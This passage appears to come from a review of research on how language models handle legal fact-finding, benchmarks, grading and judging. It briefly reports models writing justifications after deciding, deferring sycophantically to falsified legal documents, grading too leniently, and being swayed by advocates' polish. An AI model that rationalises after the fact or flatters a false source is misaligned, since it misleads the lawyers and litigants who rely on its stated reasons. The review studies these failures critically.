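Several groups have language models act out a trial. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models play the judge and both parties in 100 Chinese civil cases, with stages for presenting and challenging evidence. A language model, Kimi-K2.5, scored the resulting judgments against the real ones. Acting out the trial raised the overall score from 5.11 to 5.19 when Kimi-K2.5 also played the judge. With two other judge models, the score rose from 4.68 to 5.03 and from 4.98 to 5.31. The clearest gains were in deciding who was liable. These results are weak evidence about fact-finding, because the simulated judge apparently received the facts the real court had found. The researchers describe a separate experiment that removes those facts.

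In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors tended to stick to their early impressions, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had favoured the side it read last. The set-ups differ too much to say which tendency is more typical. The 2026 study replaced testimony and cross-examination with a speech by the defendant, so its jurors had no conflicting witnesses to weigh.

There is little evidence on this step. None of these studies gives a model the original documents and full testimony, asks for a finding on each element under the right burden and standard, and checks each finding separately. Nearly all the work on complete cases is Chinese. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of more than 100,000 Chinese court records, some with video, which might allow a more realistic test.

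### Models that represent the evidence explicitly

An older approach represents each item of evidence and its effect separately. One version uses argument schemes, which Santosh and colleagues describe as stereotypical patterns of reasoning with premises and exceptions. For example, if a witness in a position to know something testifies to it, one may conclude that it is true, unless she is lying or mistaken. Pell's testimony that she never lent Harker anything fits this pattern. The scheme shows which premise Harker's lawyer must attack, but not how much a successful attack should weaken the conclusion.

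Probability supplies the amounts. If $H_P$ is the prosecution's explanation, $H_D$ the defence's and $E$ the evidence, then

$\dfrac{P(H_P \mid E)}{P(H_D \mid E)} = \dfrac{P(E \mid H_P)}{P(E \mid H_D)} \times \dfrac{P(H_P)}{P(H_D)}$

Suppose 40% of people who mean to keep a bicycle repaint it, compared with 4% of borrowers. The paint then multiplies the odds of the prosecution's explanation over Harker's by ten. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Suppose also that 60% of keepers and 20% of borrowers still have the bicycle after five weeks. That triples the odds to 30 to 1, or 97%. But this assumes that the two facts are independent. If 60% of the few borrowers who repaint a bicycle also keep it that long, the five weeks add nothing and the odds stay at 10 to 1.

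A Bayesian network tracks such dependencies in a graph. As *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) explains, the nodes stand for hypotheses and items of evidence, and the links stand for the probabilistic relations between them. The user enters the evidence, and the software computes the probability of each hypothesis. The user can then change a single item and see how the probabilities shift, which applies the changed-fact test to evidence.

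A Bayesian network takes work to build. A yes/no node that depends on four others needs 16 probabilities, and nobody has statistics on how often borrowers repaint bicycles, so an expert has to estimate most of the probabilities. Argument models likewise need experts to set out the structure of each dispute. Santosh and colleagues expect language models to take over some of this work, but say it is an open question whether language models can turn large bodies of legal material into correct formal models. If a language model supplied the probabilities, the network would combine them consistently, but the result would be only as good as the model's guesses.

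## Whether written legal analysis by language models shows reasoning

After finding the facts and applying the law, a court must explain its decision. A language model, unlike an outcome classifier, can also write out its reasons, and a lawyer can check whether they cover every legal element, cite real facts and support the conclusion.

A model that gives good reasons for its answer may not have used them to reach it. Suppose a model convicts Harker and explains that five weeks and a coat of paint are "equivalent to an outright taking". The word "sprayed" may have settled the verdict, and the model may then have written a justification to fit. The results of Sadhu and colleagues and the scope laundering in the contract tests both suggest that this happens.

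Legal realists suspect that judges, too, give written reasons that don't reflect how they reached their decisions. A reader who only wants a sound argument about Harker can check the argument itself. How the model reached its answer matters if she wants to predict how it will treat other borrowers, whose facts may differ, such as one who owns no paint.

### LegalBench

Most legal benchmarks score only a model's answer, not its reasoning. LegalBench, which includes the hearsay questions, is a collection of 162 tasks that lawyers and computer scientists put together in 2023. Most are classification tasks in which a model labels a contract clause, a line from a privacy policy or a short story, and a program checks the label against the answer key.

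On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's public *LegalBench* ranking of 149 models with a score of 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.30%. The top 38 models were within 4.5 points of one another. They included a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 84.32%, so scores on this test barely differ between models a year and a half apart.

A score near 89% shows that a model can sort short legal texts much as the lawyers who labelled them did, across many areas of law. It doesn't show where the errors are. If every task counts equally, a model could get 100% on 130 tasks and 42% on the other 32 and average about 89%. Some labels are also open to dispute. LegalBench borrows tasks from ContractNLI, the contract collection that Wang and colleagues partly relabelled under strict logic. A model that reads contracts with strict logic would lose points on those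 tasks.

The tasks also begin after a lawyer has done much of the work. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that somebody has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and identified the question. And a label doesn't show how the model chose it.

### GPT-5.4 on free speech at Strasbourg

GPT-5.4, which scored 86.04% on LegalBench, is also the model that Raina and colleagues tested on free-speech cases at the University of Copenhagen. They graded its reasons as well as its predictions. Article 10 of the European Convention suits this because the Court follows four fixed steps. It asks whether the state interfered with somebody's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In logical form:

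violation = interference AND NOT (lawful AND legitimate aim AND necessary)

The model received the Court's account of the facts and the national law, about 5,000 words per case, and wrote an assessment and a prediction. The researchers compared three prompts. The simplest described only the task and the format of the answer. The second also gave the four steps as written by a legal expert. With the third, the model derived the steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10 and then followed them.

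Three senior law students trained in Strasbourg law graded the answers. For each case they saw the facts, the Court's assessment and the model's answers to two of the three prompts, side by side. They marked whether each step was present, rated from 1 to 5 how fully the answer dealt with it compared with the Court's assessment, and rated how concise the whole answer was. Three language models graded the same answers.

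| Prompt | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (model graders) | Conciseness (students) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format only | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 3.87 | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 4.38 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Steps inferred from the Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| *Always answering "violation"* | | | | | 17 of 22 (77%) |

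The expert's prompt produced the best-rated reasoning but did not improve accuracy. Raina and colleagues also compared individual answers and found that those with the right outcome were hardly more comprehensive (4.27) than those with the wrong one (4.20). They conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning quality.

The conclusion is plausible, but 22 cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since each one changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. A program with a 77% chance of guessing each outcome correctly would get 20 or more right about one time in eleven, so even a model that reasoned its way to 20 correct outcomes would not have clearly beaten the baseline. Contamination is also a risk for roughly half the cases.

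Besides the Court's version of the facts, the model received a list of the precedents the Court had cited, with instructions to put them in the right places. A real forecaster would not have this list. It is a form of leakage, since citations can help to predict who wins, as they did for Tippett and colleagues. This help makes the model's failure to beat the baseline a little more telling.

The rise in the ratings is less impressive because the expert's prompt listed the same four steps that the students were grading, which would lead a model to cover more of them. Under the plain prompt, which didn't list the steps, GPT-5.4 still covered 96% of them, so it evidently had already learned the test. It most often left out lawfulness, which was missing from about 10% of these answers.

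The model does worse when it has to apply the test. In a Turkish case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the model, given the expert's prompt, analysed lawfulness at length and found strong support for the view that the interference was unlawful. Under the formula above, an unlawful interference is a violation, so the analysis should have ended there. Instead, the model went on to the next step without deciding whether the interference was lawful. It also relied on a lower court ruling that Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned.

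Both answers that the students compared scored 2 out of 5 on necessity. The Court had accepted that outside messages could be hidden in a large pile of photocopies and that prison staff could not reasonably be expected to read all the copies, but the model missed this. Its shortcomings on lawfulness are understandable, because the Court relied on neither party disputing the legal basis, and the model had not seen the parties' submissions.

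The model cited the facts accurately. It never referred to a paragraph that didn't exist, and it cited more than 80% of the paragraphs in its input that the Court had relied on. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, which made it more likely to include the right ones.

None of this grading covers the computation that led to the prediction. GPT-5.4 produced between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case, more than it wrote in its answer, and OpenAI does not release that text. OpenAI may provide a short summary, but under the plain prompt the summary was empty half the time. Raina and colleagues compare the hidden reasoning to a student's rough notes, which examiners don't mark. The comparison is fair for grading the answer, but it doesn't show whether the hidden reasoning and the answer agree.

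### What law professors preferred

A study published at about the same time seems to suggest the opposite. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. A quarter were hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to new facts. The rest asked about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines, or the policy behind a rule.

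Each professor answered ten questions that a colleague had written. They had about three minutes per answer and were asked not to do research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to keep to the length of the professors' answers, mostly 50 to 108 words. The professors then saw two unlabelled answers at a time and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

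The professors preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and 74% of the time on hypotheticals. All 16 favoured the models, the least enthusiastic in 56% of comparisons. Some of the study's 2,918 comparisons were between the two models, though it is usually summarised as if the 75% applied to all of them. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' as likely to harm a student's learning, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

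Blind comparison matters here because knowing who wrote a document can affect how people rate it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the correctness of the same documents at 4.69 on average when they were labelled as written by a person, and at 4.21 when labelled as written by an AI. Even in a blind comparison, the professors might have recognized the models' style or simply preferred it. Longer answers won more often. But when Salinas and colleagues predicted the professors' choices from length, clarity, structure and similar features, the models won more often than predicted.

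The professors' task differs from the Court's. Suppose a student asks whether a shop's advertisement counts as an offer. A good short answer is that it usually doesn't, unless its terms are so definite that nothing remains to negotiate. A professor can prefer this answer to a colleague's muddled one without deciding any case. In court, the parties would argue over whether a particular advertisement was definite enough, with evidence on both sides, and the judge would have to pick a winner.

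The preferred answer may also be wrong, and the professors had to choose one even if they disliked both. Salinas and colleagues think two opposing answers to a legal question can both be good, so they did not ask the professors to grade correctness. Raina and colleagues' students compared each answer with a court's full assessment, a much harder standard than what a colleague can write in three minutes. In the Stanford study, the harm flags come closest to measuring correctness, and the models did better on them too.

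GPT-5.4 appears in both studies. It came second, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and above all the professors, when Salinas and colleagues used another language model to rank more systems. But on the Strasbourg cases it failed to beat always predicting a violation. A system that explains law very well but weighs disputed facts less well could produce both results. The Copenhagen students also rated GPT-5.4's writing highly. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* quotes the project's leader, Julian Nyarko, as saying the team was not recommending wholesale adoption of AI tutors. The study did not measure whether students learned more.

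### Models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models. Salinas and colleagues report that their grader, Llama 4 Maverick, matched the majority of professors about as well as the most representative professor did, but Raina and colleagues found that their three graders agreed only weakly with the students. On comprehensiveness, the rank correlation with the students' average was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

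Both results are less clear than they seem. A grader that always picked the machine-written answer would agree with the professors about 75% of the time, and would also rank every model above every professor, as Llama did. At Copenhagen, the graders matched the students on 96% to 98% of judgments about whether a step was present, but always answering "yes" would have matched about as often because nearly all the steps were present.

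The Copenhagen students also barely agreed with one another once the researchers corrected for chance. Their coefficient for comprehensiveness was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 among the model graders. Raina and colleagues explain that almost all the students' scores were 4 or 5, which leaves little agreement for such a coefficient to detect, and that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The same clustering would lower the model graders' correlations with the students. If we treat 0.09 as the correlation between any two students, the average of three students would correlate at most about 0.48 with the scores of a perfect grader, so 0.33 is respectable. We can't tell from the data whether the model graders share a bias, as the researchers believe, or whether the students' scores were too noisy for any grader to match.

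Disagreement among human graders is normal in law. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, the same German exam can receive grades several points apart on an 18-point scale. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 would mean that they all gave the same grades.

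Model graders can also be too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o graded language models' answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Its prompt included the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still gave the answers much higher scores than the human examiners did. The gap was widest for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, both of which a fluent writer can imitate. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer graders may be stricter, as Claude Opus 4.7 was at Copenhagen.

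The usual remedy is to replace the overall grade with many small questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, had legal experts write 12,337 criteria for 649 Chinese legal questions. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a grading model decides only whether the answer meets it. A program then computes

$\text{score} = \dfrac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$

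For a question about Harker, an expert might give 8 points for stating that theft requires an intention to deprive permanently, 6 for applying section 6 to the five weeks, 4 for discussing dishonesty, and −7 for claiming that returning the bicycle always rules out theft. An answer that states the rule, discusses dishonesty and makes the false claim would score 8 + 4 − 7 = 5 of the 18 available points, or 28%. Style earns points only if a criterion mentions it.

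This method makes the grader's work easier to check, but it gives no credit for a good argument that the experts didn't foresee. The way the team selected questions also builds in the assumption that larger models answer better. Chen and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen3 answer each question, and reviewed the criteria when the larger versions did not score higher. They dropped questions that still failed to separate good answers from bad ones. This removes badly written criteria, but it may also remove questions on which a larger model really is no better. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that larger models are better at law.

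### Altered sources

Lawyers who ask a model for an analysis often attach the relevant documents or use a tool that searches for them. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when those documents are wrong. The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU laws, such as whether one law repeals another, extends its validity or makes it obsolete. The models answered without the documents, then with the genuine documents, and then with versions in which the researchers had changed details such as a date, a law's scope or the relation between two provisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with the results of a similar test on medical questions.

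| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, genuine documents | EU law, altered documents | Medicine, no documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the altered documents led most models to particular wrong answers. Gemini must have answered at least 56% of the questions correctly from memory and then incorrectly when given the altered text. The prompt allowed the models to disregard documents that seemed misleading.

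Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more fragile in law than in medicine, and that larger models defer more to false authority. The evidence for both claims is mixed. Four of the seven models they tested, including Qwen3 8B and Llama, did worse with altered medical documents than with altered legal ones. Llama's relatively good result of 31.8% is probably due to its poor use of documents in general, which makes it hard to mislead with altered ones. The genuine documents didn't help it much either.

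It is also unclear what a good model should have done. Following the provided text over memory counted as a success in the SARA tests with changed statutes, but it counts as a failure here. The wording alone may not distinguish an amended law from a falsified one, and a lawyer who received a doctored copy of a regulation might well be fooled, though she could check the official database, which the models in this test could not do. The result does show that the quality of a model's analysis depends on the documents it receives, and that a confident tone does not indicate that it has compared them with what it already knows.

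The study also tested how the models handle the multiple-choice format, using three sets of law questions from a widely used general exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87% right, and still got 65% right when the researchers showed it only the four options without the question. Either the correct option often looks different from the others, or the model remembered the exam, which has been public for years. Both explanations are reasons to doubt that scores on such questions measure legal reasoning. The model scored 52% when the researchers replaced the right answer with "none of the provided options is correct".

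All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. It would still be difficult to tell a new law from a false one.

### Better-argued submissions

Judges are also supposed to listen to the parties' arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much an advocate's quality affects a model's verdict. The study used 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups, using these or other models, then acted as judge, each time reading one argument for each side, written by different models.

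Every advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments should pick each of them about half the time. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the $n$ cases in which they meet, the judge's persuadability is

$p = \dfrac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$

A value of 0.25 means that the stronger advocate in a pair won 75% of the pair's cases. On average across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the judge.

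The table shows four of the judges. Each cell has two figures because the advocates sometimes wrote from the facts alone and sometimes also saw a summary of the arguments in the real case.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairs | Stronger advocate wins, widest gap between advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60–61% | 68–72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60–61% | 73–75% |
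| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 68–70% | 90–91% |

The averages slightly overstate the effect. The formula does not account for which advocate won more often, so chance differences count as persuasion. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times before each judge under each condition, and a judge deciding by coin toss would score roughly 54% instead of 50%. The effect is still real for every judge tested, and 90% is far above the chance level.

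Being open to argument is part of a judge's job, and in these cases experienced judges had found both answers defensible. A better advocate might deserve to win more often because she noticed a point the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving the advocates the real arguments, which should help the weaker ones catch up. The figures hardly changed for most judges, so the advantage seems to come less from finding arguments than from developing or presenting them, which is harder to defend as a reason for a different verdict.

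A low figure isn't necessarily good either. In the match-up between the most and least persuasive advocates, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the weakest models in the study, was the judge swayed least. Suttle and Lillis warn that such a model may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. A judge should change its mind for a good new point and ignore polish, but a single number can't separate the effects of the two.

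Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026) reports the researchers' concern that AI judges could favour parties with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools. Human judges may do so too, but the study did not include any for comparison.

### Questions from people without lawyers

Lou and Shin cite figures showing that about three quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Surveyed federal judges and court clerks said that filings by people without lawyers often omit important information or bury it in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges rated claims drafted by laypeople below those drafted by lawyers from the same facts.

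Benchmarks usually remove the difficulty of unclear or incomplete questions. Even *LEXRUBRIC*, which draws on more than 50,000 real user questions, includes only those that passed a filter for clarity and completeness, and the team rewrote some that were unclear.

To make the questions difficult again, Lou and Shin distorted 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams. They added a typing error to every fourth, third or second word, so that "legal" might become "lgal" or "lehal". Separately, they surrounded the question with sentences describing beautiful scenery, or scattered such sentences between its lines. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy generally fell, and the three models' ranking changed.

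This is a small demonstration, as Lou and Shin acknowledge. With 100 questions, a score has a standard error of four or five points. All three models are small and old. GPT-4.1 nano sometimes began its answer by pointing out a likely typo. Few people misspell every second word, and scenery is easy to recognise as irrelevant.

The distortions also leave out what the surveyed judges complained about most. Someone in Harker's position would probably spell well enough, but he might write three paragraphs about how unfriendly Pell has been, call the whole thing a misunderstanding, and never mention the paint. A model would then have to ask him what he did with the bicycle before it could say anything useful about section 6. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases with missing numbers come closer to this situation, but a gap is more obvious in a tax calculation than in a story about a borrowed bicycle.
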